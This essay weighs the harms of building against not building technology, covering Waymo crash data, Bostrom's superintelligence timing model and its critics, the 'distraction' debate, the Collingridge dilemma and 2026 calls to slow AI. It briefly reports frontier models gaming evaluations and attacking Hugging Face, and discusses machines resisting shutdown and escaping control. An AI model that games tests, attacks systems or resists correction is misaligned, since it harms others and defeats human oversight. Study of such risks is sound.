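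The reduction in crashes varied widely between cities. It was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The researchers also had to judge which crashes people would have reported, and a different judgement would change the numbers somewhat.

Still, other studies have found similar results. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a paper on the types of crash that automated cars have, cites an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles that found 80% fewer crashes with injuries. Waymo's own figures, which cover 271.3 million miles to June 2026, show 82% fewer. The estimate barely changed as the mileage grew 38-fold, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Waymo has a stake in the result, but it takes its crash counts from reports it must file with the federal government, and it publishes the data so that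 others can check the calculations.

Human-driven cars are getting safer too, so comparing self-driving cars with the average car on the road may overstate their advantage. To account for this, the insurer Swiss Re compared injury claims against Waymo with those against recent human-driven models that have features such as automatic emergency braking. Waymo (2024) reported that its cars had 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles.

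The evidence is weaker on deaths, which are what Kalra and Groves modelled. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, about one for every 86 million miles driven. At that rate, there would be only about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison. But Waymo's cars had about three crashes involving serious injury or death where human drivers would have had about 58, so it would be surprising if they did not also save lives.

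These results also come almost entirely from one company, Waymo, driving in good weather and mostly on surface streets. According to IIHS, other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Someone who argued in 2015 that driverless cars would save lives was right about Waymo, but there isn't enough public data to tell whether they were right about its competitors.

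Waymo's record shows that the people a technology harms are easier to identify than the people it protects. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reported that in September 2025 a motorcyclist in Arizona ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road, and died after another car hit him and drove away. A federal incident report covers his death. Waymo estimates that its cars have avoided 841 injury crashes, but no reports exist for those, and the people who would have been in them don't know it.

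Kalra's fear of a backlash proved partly right. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year. But the backlash did not stop the industry, and Waymo continued to expand.

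The car evidence strongly supports the view that declining to build something can also cause harm. If Google had dropped the project in 2009 because a driverless car might kill someone, many more people would probably have been hurt. But it is a poor argument for ignoring possible harms, because Waymo considered them closely. The company lists the hazards its system might create and sets standards it must meet before each release. In May 2026 it paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how the cars handle construction sites, although federal data showed no such incident in Phoenix. The pause had a drawback, since some passengers presumably took those trips with human drivers, but Waymo apparently thought it was worthwhile.

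### Bostrom's calculation for superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that not building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, also causes harm. His 2014 book persuaded many people to worry about superintelligence, so this argument came as a surprise. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a sufficiently capable AI might cure most of what kills them.

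In his simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence now or never does. Let *p* be the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately. If it never happens, the average person alive today has about 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. If it succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At a constant risk of 0.07% a year, people would live for an average of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. Launching therefore increases life expectancy if

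(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − *p* > 0.029, so *p* must be below about 97%. On these assumptions, a launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone would still be worthwhile, because the remaining 10% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 140 years.

This result depends mostly on the 1,400 years, a forecast about medicine that nobody can test yet. Bostrom also considers the possibility that superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that people can expect 60 years instead of 40. The condition then becomes (1 − *p*) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk falls to about 33%, which is still much higher than most people would accept.

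The next model allows humanity to wait. About 2.5% of people die each year in the meantime, but safety research makes the eventual launch less dangerous. Suppose the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*, and let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. Life expectancy is then highest if the launch happens after

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

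years, or immediately if the answer is negative.

Suppose the initial risk is 50%. If research reduces it by 10% a year, the best time to launch is in about nine years, when the risk is down to 19%. If research reduces it by 90% a year, the best wait is less than two years. If research reduces it by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately and accept the full 50% risk, because deaths during the wait would outweigh the gain in safety. These assumptions therefore imply that a field that is bad at making AI safe should sometimes hurry, which is a good reason to examine them closely.

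Bostrom then makes the models more realistic. People may care less about years in the distant future, or value the first extra decade of life more than the hundredth, and both generally favour waiting longer. A much better quality of life after superintelligence would favour launching sooner. He pays particular attention to when safety research is most productive. Researchers can learn more once they have the system to study, so the best plan in many of his scenarios is to develop it quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If safety tests are available, the plan should depend on their results instead of a fixed date.

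A less noticed result of Bostrom's model is that if treatments for ageing arrived before superintelligence, fewer people would die while humanity waited, which would make a longer wait more acceptable. Specialised medical AI might help to produce such treatments. A researcher who accepts everything in the model could therefore reasonably work on medical AI and leave superintelligence to others for now.

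The mathematician Olle Häggström objected in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) that Bostrom's paper counts only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent later generations from existing, and many people think this is most of what makes it terrible. Bostrom states this restriction openly and leaves the interests of future generations for another paper. Häggström finds that inadequate because Bostrom can still say that the reckless conclusions are not his recommendations.

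Replying to similar criticism after the paper appeared, Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't argue that this moral view is correct, or endorse it all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view. He added that governments already care far more about their present citizens than about people who might live thousands of years from now. That is probably true, but giving future people little weight is very different from giving them none. The difference matters because when Bostrom considered everyone who might ever live, in his 2003 work, he found that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely.

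Häggström also complains that Bostrom mostly counts years and quality of life, not what people want. He suspects that most people would be appalled by the offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030. Bostrom does consider that people care about others, but he argues that this roughly cancels out, because grandparents who would delay AI for their grandchildren's sake have grandchildren who would speed it up for theirs. Häggström points out that this covers only concern for people who already exist. It also omits the wish that humanity should survive.

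Häggström's strongest objection is about consent. Surgeons ask their patients before a dangerous operation, and the surgery in Bostrom's analogy would have about eight billion patients. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. Bostrom's paper doesn't address this. A dying person might answer that nobody asked for her consent to wait. That is a fair reply to a permanent ban, but a less convincing reason for a company to proceed without asking anyone.

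Adding up life expectancy across people also causes a problem. In a footnote, Bostrom allows *p* to stand for the fraction of humanity that dies, instead of the chance that everyone does. As one commenter noticed, killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would then meet the simple condition, since average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Almost nobody would accept this, so the simple condition can't settle the matter even for people alive today.

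Bostrom writes that his analysis supports no particular policy prescription, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as moving development into secret military programmes or turning into a permanent ban that nobody intended. But Häggström wants him to take responsibility for his research priorities too. Bostrom chose what policymakers would read by publishing the case for speed first and leaving the analysis of future generations for later. He has since said that this second analysis might never get done.

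### When the cost of not building is large

Waymo's self-driving cars and superintelligence might both save many lives, but that alone doesn't show that any particular engineer or company would do much harm by not working on them. The harm depends on whether the work would succeed, whether others would soon do it anyway, and whether people could make up for the loss later.

Suppose a team could build a medical device that would save 10,000 lives a year if it worked, but puts the work off for two years because of a danger that nobody has observed. If the device was certain to work and nobody else builds one, the delay leads to 20,000 deaths that could have been prevented. If another team builds one after three months, the number falls to 2,500. If the device also had only a one-in-five chance of working, the expected number is 500. The harm from delay varies widely across these cases, although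 the decision is the same from the team's point of view.

People who emphasise the harm of not building often neglect the chance of failure. They pick examples such as driverless cars, where at least one company succeeded, rather than the many promising projects that took years of work and helped nobody. An engineer has to decide whether to work on a project before she knows if it will succeed. Bostrom's calculation has the same weakness, since most of the benefit comes from assuming that a successful superintelligence would also solve ageing.

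Avoiding work causes less harm if someone else does it instead, because people go without the technology for less time. A single engineer at a large company is probably easy to replace. Google's car project, which became Waymo, may have been much harder to replace in 2009, because it needed 11 years to open a public service and one of its main competitors has since left the business. In frontier AI, Bostrom estimates that the leading developer is only a few months ahead. If that developer pauses, its pause effectively ends when a competitor catches up.

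Even a delay of a few months could matter. If superintelligence prevented all 170,000 daily deaths as soon as it arrived, a three-month delay would lead to about 15 million deaths. Replaceability alone therefore doesn't make the expected harm from delay small in Bostrom's example. The possibilities that the technology might not work or might kill everyone reduce it much more.

The discount can also be too large. The second team in the example may have dropped another useful project to build the device, and part of the loss then falls on the people that project would have helped. This matters most where skilled people are scarce. On the other hand, the first team presumably spends its two years on something else. If it builds a different device that saves 8,000 lives a year, most of the loss disappears even if no other team takes its place.

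Replaceability applies to harm as well. A company that says it must build a dangerous system because competitors will build it anyway is claiming that its own refusal would change little. If it also claims that refusing would deprive millions of people of a cure, the two arguments weaken each other, because the same competitors would presumably develop the cure. Replaceability has little bearing on engineers who would refuse certain work on principle, whatever their competitors did.

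How well people can recover from a delay depends on what they lose. Someone who waits two years for a device that restores hearing loses two years of hearing, but can then use the device for the rest of her life. Someone who dies while waiting for a heart device gets no benefit when it arrives. This is why Bostrom's focus on people alive today matters so much. They can't recover from dying before the technology arrives, whereas later generations would lose very little if it came 20 years late and lasted for thousands of years, though they would lose everything if a careless launch meant that they were never born.

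When a team delays a project by two years, people lose two years of its benefits, but they may lose all of them if the work never resumes. Teams that stop work because of a possible harm can make this less likely by deciding in advance what evidence would allow them to start again.

These calculations estimate the harm caused by delay, which is sometimes worth accepting. In the invented case, each month of delay leads to about 830 deaths if nobody else builds the device. Suppose a month of testing has a one-in-ten chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 10,000 people. The test saves 1,000 lives on average, so the team should run it, even though nobody has seen the fault and the delay will certainly lead to deaths. If the chance were one in twenty, the test would save only 500 lives on average, and the team should release the device without it.

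## The argument that present harms should come before imagined ones

Bostrom's calculation weighs a cure for ageing against the extinction of humanity, and nobody has observed either. Some critics think that researchers, ethicists and governments spend too much effort on such possibilities while technology harms people now. They accept that harms should influence what engineers build, but only harms that people have observed.

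The philosopher Alfred Nordmann laid the groundwork for this view in *If and Then* (2007), before the dispute about AI took its present form. He was writing about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Enthusiasts expected it to bring much longer lives, sharper minds and direct links between brains and machines.

### How an "if" becomes a "then"

Nordmann complained about sentences in which the speaker starts with a technology that might be possible, stops treating it as doubtful, and ends with a consequence that needs attention now.

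Nordmann's clearest example is about ageing. If people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. He accepts this as a legitimate hypothetical, but it easily turns into the claim that anyone who doubts the research will succeed is complicit in murder, so everyone must support it however remote the chance. The hypothetical treatment is then used to justify a duty to fund the research today, without any new evidence that the research would work.

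Extrapolation is one of several ways the doubt can disappear. In 2002, paralysed patients with implanted electrodes could send a computer 2 bits of information a minute, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. According to the draft minutes of one workshop, patients might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann objected that this treated "if the trend continues" as almost certain.

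Another way is to reverse the burden of proof. Bostrom wrote in 2006 that assuming AI was impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, so people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann replied that being unable to rule something out is a poor reason to take it seriously. Nordmann was right about the logic, although Bostrom's 50 years now looks cautious.

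Nordmann thought this mattered because ethical concern is scarce. While ethicists debated machines that might one day read minds, surgeons were already using deep-brain stimulation, implanting electrodes that change how patients move and feel. The treatment can relieve tremors and severe depression at the flick of a switch, but it also raises questions about dependence on a device and about who holds the remote control. He thought these questions deserved the attention that mind-reading was getting.

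Nordmann criticised promoters and opponents of these technologies alike, because someone who denounces immortality as a threat has already accepted that it is coming. His argument therefore counts against imagined benefits as much as imagined harms, and an engineer who uses it to dismiss extinction can't then cite a cure for ageing as a reason to hurry. Bostrom's point that 170,000 people die every day makes delay look deadly only if superintelligence would prevent those deaths. Assuming that it would is very close to the step Nordmann objected to in 2007.

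Nordmann accepted some concern about the future. He approved of how people had responded to global warming, first satisfying themselves that the trend was real and then looking for ways to slow it. Nobody, he remarked, was calling for ethical consideration of life under water. He cared whether people could check a forecast against present conditions, and they can do this for some forecasts of distant harm.

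### In defence of speculation

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in the same journal in 2008. She argued that keeping speculation out of ethics would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important ethical projects. She considered the issue of speculation a distraction and thought people should concentrate on whatever is most valuable, whether or not it is current or likely. She also pointed out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can favour preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough.

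This is a good answer to the point about scarcity. Somebody with one hour to spend on ethics should spend it where it does the most good, and that could be on a remote disaster. It is a weaker answer to Nordmann's complaint about credulity, because deciding where the hour does the most good requires some idea of how likely each outcome is, and he thought people were fooling themselves about those likelihoods.

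Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, defended speculation in a way that depends less on how likely the imagined harms are. Looking mainly at computing, and drawing on the history of environmental ethics, she argued that speculation can bring out values that people would otherwise ignore, suggest new ways to frame an issue, and prompt questions that nobody would otherwise ask. For example, a team building a patient-lifting robot might imagine a hospital where robots do all the lifting, and realise that it has never asked whether patients find a nurse's touch reassuring, which is a useful question even if no such hospital ever exists.

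Roboticists and philosophers have had the same argument about robot rights. *Speculating About Robot Moral Standing* describes how the philosopher David Gunkel defends the topic against the charge that it is too far-fetched to discuss. He thinks ethicists should stress-test existing moral positions, including their ideas about who deserves moral consideration.

Nordmann could accept much of this. He didn't object to philosophers using improbable scenarios to learn about people's values, as long as they didn't start believing the scenarios. He and his colleague Arie Rip later asked for a "reality check" on a technology's promises before any ethical debate about it, according to *From Nano to Quantum*. Grunwald, in *Explorative Nanophilosophy*, likewise accepts speculation as long as its users are clear about how little they know, but he denies that it counts as applied ethics. This suggests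 that engineers can reasonably raise questions about an imagined harm but would need further evidence to justify cancelling a project over it.

### Extinction and the competition for attention

The AI version of the argument became common in 2023. In May of that year, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including many who were building AI.

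Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in Undark that "money and attention are finite" and that concern about extinction would take both away from work on biased systems, surveillance, lost jobs and environmental damage. He also suspected that companies preferred to focus on extinction because it was cheap. Fixing present harms takes staff and money, whereas he expected "mitigating" extinction to mean white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic computer science laboratories.

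Calo's suspicion is hard to reconcile with his point about money. If work on extinction costs a pittance, as he wrote, it can't take much money from anything else. It would have to do any damage mainly by diverting attention, since legislators who are busy with extinction put less pressure on companies over bias.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema from the same year, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explained in more detail how this could happen. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics have time for only a few problems, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. Some rules might also conflict. Limiting the open release of AI models could help prevent a system from escaping human control, but it could also hamper efforts to prevent monopolies and make AI transparent.

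The essay's four authors, one of them a Google vice president, also claimed that putting extinction first may impair work on known harms, but that putting known harms first doesn't impair work on extinction. For example, they thought the best protection against manipulation by a superintelligent machine was to tackle today's AI-assisted scams. This is plausible for manipulation but less so for other dangers, since checking a hiring tool for racial bias does little to keep a much more capable system under control. They also conceded that some research on existential risk would have immediate benefits, so it doesn't always compete with work on present harms.

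They compared AI with asteroids. A large asteroid could wipe out humanity, but governments spend little on deflecting one because a strike is so unlikely. The comparison works only if extinction by AI is also very unlikely. They believed it was, partly because people would have several chances to intervene before a machine could survive without people. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction by AI at more than 10% within a decade. If he is right, a legislator who turns from bias to extinction has not been distracted. Much of the disagreement about whether extinction is a distraction is about how likely it is.

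Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) applied Nordmann's complaint to AI policy in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They wrote that people first assume superintelligence might arrive, then treat its arrival as a fact that policy must work around, even though whether to build it is a political choice. They also objected to multiplying a small chance of extinction by an almost endless number of future people, because the result outweighs any harm to anyone alive. That is a fair criticism of one argument for worrying about extinction, but the worry doesn't depend on counting future people. A 1% chance of killing the eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Their better point is that such a probability is a personal judgement that nobody can check by counting past cases.

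In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for slower AI development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, replied in The Intercept that talk of existential risk was a convenient way to avoid known harms. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing, and she listed the use of AI in war among the things the executives left out. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, in Prospect that October, complained that the industry had been allowed to set the terms of the debate, and that journalists assumed the people building AI must know best how dangerous it is.

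Calo's explanation from 2023 fits these warnings less well. A real slowdown would be expensive for the companies and might reduce the demand for new data centres, and Lennard herself noted that AI stocks had fallen during the alarm. But Ball's complaint doesn't depend on the executives' motives. When they argue in public, even sincerely, about how fast to build the next system, the public hears less about whether schools and armies should be using the present ones.

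In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke the distraction argument into premises and found it largely unsupported. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute. They observed that President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs, and that California's governor signed bills against deepfakes while vetoing one about catastrophic risk. These examples show that politicians could still act on present harms, but they don't show how much more politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs may exist.

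### What the headlines did to public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the claim directly. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

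The researchers randomly assigned people to groups that read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

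If extinction stories distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should rate these harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the difference between the two groups in points. The third experiment repeated measurements from the first two.

| What participants rated | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (first) | +0.25 |
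| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. Only one of the six results for immediate harm, a fall of 0.42 in its perceived impact, suggests that the headlines distracted people from it. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Most of the increases in concern about immediate harm were also too uncertain to count as evidence, so the experiments don't show that extinction stories raise that concern. Whichever headlines they read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and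 more likely to do so.

These results are good evidence that a few alarming stories don't make people forget about bias or misinformation, but weaker evidence about the effect of months of coverage. A rating scale also lets people express concern about every risk at once, whereas a legislature with limited time has to choose among them. Hoes and Gilardi measured only public concern, while the critics were also talking about research money, staff and laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens in institutions.

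### Where the researchers and the money go

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 for work on safety, which includes extinction risk, or ethics, which includes bias and other present harms. They found 2,874 papers on safety alone, 2,959 on ethics alone and 609 on both.

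Safety had therefore not crowded ethics out of these conferences. The two fields together made up only about 6% of the papers, so each had far more to gain from the rest of AI research than from the other. But a nearly even split can't show how many ethics papers researchers would have written if fewer people had worried about extinction. The label "safety" also covers problems that researchers can already observe in real models, such as reward gaming.

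Roytburg and Miller also found that 83% of collaborations took place within one field or the other. They consider this a serious division, and it probably slows the exchange of ideas. The figure also suggests that few established researchers are moving from work on bias to work on extinction, although it doesn't show how newcomers choose between the two. The division may be shallower than the figure implies, because about half of the researchers with at least two of these papers had used vocabulary from both fields.

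The evidence on funding is weaker. Loi and colleagues point out that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, directed $336 million to AI safety research. But in October 2025 the MacArthur Foundation announced, in *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, that ten foundations would spend $500 million over five years on AI's effects on areas such as work, democracy and education. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, its largest grant to the group up to then.

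Funding for work on present harms did not collapse, but nobody seems to have compared it with AI safety funding on equal terms. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, for example, deliberately leaves out work on fairness, privacy and jobs. Funding totals also don't show what donors would otherwise have funded. If Open Philanthropy had not funded AI safety, it might have spent the money on pandemics, in which case people working on algorithmic bias would have been no better off.

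A better test would be to track particular budgets. If a company closed its fairness team in the same year that it opened one for superintelligence, the critics would have a strong case. Calo reported that technology companies had laid off privacy, security and ethics staff, but he attributed the layoffs to shareholders, who had rewarded the companies for them. Cost-cutting could explain those layoffs even if nobody had worried about extinction.

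### Letting demonstrated harm guide research

People who want present harms dealt with first agree with supporters of the benefit-first stance that engineers should stop worrying about extinction, but the two groups disagree about what should happen once someone has demonstrated a harm. Under the benefit-first stance, a company fixes the problem and continues the project. Calo, Richards and colleagues, and AlgorithmWatch want the record of harm to help decide which projects get money and staff in the first place.

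Suppose a company's face-recognition system works well for most people but often misidentifies those with darker skin. Two managers could disagree about what the engineers should work on without either of them considering superintelligence. A manager who puts benefits first might assign most of the engineers to building a faster version, because it would help more customers, and a few to fixing the errors. A manager who puts demonstrated harms first would assign most of them to fixing the errors, and might not let the police use the system until they had finished.

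Nordmann's critique also makes the benefit-first stance harder to use, because he wants engineers to ask whether a promised technology is credible and whether it solves an acknowledged problem. Even in 2009, driverless cars met the second test reasonably well, because people were already counting road deaths. The promise that a machine will cure ageing some years after its invention is much less credible.

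The main difficulty for the critics is that the list of demonstrated harms keeps changing. Calo wrote in 2023 that he saw no obvious path from the models of that time to an AI that could get around every effort to contain it. Frontier models have since gamed their evaluations, most visibly in the attack on Hugging Face. These incidents fall far short of extinction, but they are observed failures of control, so anyone who puts demonstrated harms first now has to include them.

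AI experts' worries also combine present and imagined harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 kinds of risk concerned them most for the years up to 2030. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, while 23.5% chose the centralisation of power and 22.1% chose disinformation. People can already observe some harm of each kind, and many experts worry about how much worse it could get.

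Someone also has to look for a harm before a test can demonstrate it, and people rarely look for harms they haven't imagined. A policy of acting only on demonstrated harms therefore depends on a few people continuing to speculate, which may be why Richards and colleagues wanted research on existential risk to continue, though they argued against making it a global priority.

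## The argument that possible harms should redirect or rule out some work

If engineers wait until somebody has demonstrated a harm, the technology may already be too widespread to change. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early in its life, but its makers don't yet know enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time they do, factories, habits, laws and other machines depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

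Leaded petrol shows how waiting for proof of harm can make the harm harder to stop. It went on sale in the United States in 1923, and by 1925 public health experts were warning that the exhaust might slowly poison people in the street. The harm was still speculative then, and by the time researchers had measured it, carmakers and refineries had built their products around lead. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021.

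The dilemma is a reason to do some early work on harms that may never come. Suppose the makers of a patient-lifting robot can limit the force of its arms for $100,000 during design, or recall and rebuild thousands of robots later for $50 million. The early change is worth making if the chance of needing it is above 0.2%, which is $100,000 divided by $50 million. If they can think of 100 such dangers, each with a 1% chance of being real, fixing them all costs $10 million and avoids an expected $50 million in losses. The team should make all 100 fixes, even though about 99 of them will guard against something that never happens.

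The answer changes if the early fixes are expensive. At $1 million each, they would cost $100 million, twice what they save. Cancelling the robot is usually the most expensive early change, so the dilemma is a much better argument for adjusting projects than for abandoning them.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem. He recommended keeping technologies easy to correct, by choosing designs that people can alter cheaply and by not relying on a single design. Jeff Hawkins expected in 2015 that engineers could easily change direction if a threat appeared, but they can do so only if somebody has done this work beforehand.

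### Redirecting a project

The mildest conclusion is that engineers should keep building but change what they build. The agenda that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote for the 2015 open letter largely takes this approach. They wanted AI systems to rest on trustworthy foundations like seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers had mathematically proved to match its specification. They also noted that a machine pursuing almost any task has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't finish the task afterwards, so they wanted researchers to design "corrigible" systems that would let people correct them or shut them down.

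No machine in 2015 could have resisted its off switch on purpose, so this was early work on a harm that might never come. Most of it needed only a few people and a whiteboard. An engineer who followed the agenda would still build her robot, but she would spend part of her time making sure people could stop it.

Russell and colleagues listed problems they already had in mind. In *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, the Dutch philosopher of technology Philip Brey (2012) proposed an unusually detailed method for finding others. He starts by separating three levels: the technology as a whole, the devices people make with it, and the ways people use each device. For the patient-lifting robot, these are robotics, the robot itself, and its use on, say, a night shift with one nurse for 30 patients. The robot might be safe in the laboratory but dangerous on that shift if the nurse is too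 far away to hear a patient object.

The next step is to forecast devices and their uses. Brey thinks engineers are the best guides to what a technology can do, but he wants historians, sociologists and people from marketing to help with the predictions. The group would start from existing forecasts. It could even take ideas from science fiction, provided that somebody then checks whether they are plausible.

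Ethicists then compare each predicted device and use with a list of values. A word like "privacy" is too vague for this, so Brey first defines it as something they can check, such as whether people can control access to information about themselves. For the robot, they ask whether a patient can stop its cameras from recording her. Finally, the ethicists judge how much each problem matters and may recommend changes to the designers or to governments.

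This method works best on harms that are inherent in a technology. People knew early on that nuclear power would produce radioactive waste, however engineers designed the reactors. The method is less reliable for particular devices and uses because it then depends on forecasts, and Brey admits that past speculation about technology has often been "way off the mark". He complained that a European project called ETICA had examined only a few types of robot in any detail. That may have been an oversight, or it may be because nobody can tell which robots people will want.

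Engineers can also change the order in which they build things. In 2002 Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means speeding up technologies that protect people and holding back those that endanger them, so that the protection arrives first. For example, a laboratory might finish its software for monitoring AI agents before it lets the agents work unsupervised. Speeding up protective technologies has a big practical advantage because a good monitoring tool is useful even if every competitor ignores Bostrom's advice, and competitors might even adopt the tool.

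It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective, though. In 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. They wanted machines to do what people want. The same technique later made ChatGPT pleasant enough for millions of people to use, which probably helped to start the AI race that many safety researchers now want to slow down.

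If this kind of speculation is enough to stop a project, it can stop any project. Kevin Kelly illustrated this on his site The Technium by taking a passage in which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum warned that bringing computers into complex human activities may be irreversible, and replacing "computer" with "printing". The passage still made sense. A cautious official in the 1450s could have said, correctly, that printing would be irreversible and that nobody could foresee its effects, but banning it would have been a disastrous mistake.

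The natural reply is that precautions should match the evidence. A vague worry may justify an afternoon's discussion or a $100,000 design change, but cancelling a project requires much better evidence. This seems right to most people on either side when the harms are ordinary. It helps less with human extinction, which is bad enough to justify almost any precaution even at very low odds. Anyone who argues from extinction therefore has to show that the chance is more than a guess. Those who called for a slowdown in 2026 tried to show this by pointing to things that had already happened.

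### Delaying until safety catches up

On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing such research. The statement had 1,324 signatures when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it a few days later.

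The signatories asked almost nothing of engineers for the time being. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they did not call on any company to slow down yet. A policy analyst who had talked to many of them said they wanted the ability to slow down later rather than a pause. This is close to applying Collingridge's advice to a whole industry by keeping the option of changing course before anyone knows whether it will be necessary.

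According to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the head of Anthropic. But the signatories were a small minority of the workforce. By a rough count on the first day, based on LinkedIn employee numbers, they made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff.

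Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superintelligence to be fatal, thought the statement much too soft. He compared AI to a bridge that some experts gave a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation and others gave more than 90%. The authorities would close it immediately, he argued, and its engineers would look ridiculous for saying only that better commutes were not guaranteed. This is a fair criticism of the wording. But closing a bridge works because nobody else can open the same one, whereas the signatories worried that if they stopped building AI, others would build it anyway.

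By September some people wanted more than preparation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. In a joint appeal on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to agree on a pace immediately, without waiting for the federal government.

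The most detailed proposal came on 12 September, in Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He explains that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense to him because researchers had no good use for the time. Models then couldn't deceive or cheat to any significant degree, so studying those dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, AI was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei now thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers had models worth studying. He accepted much of the argument that people learn safety by building, and concluded that they had now built enough to need time to learn from it.

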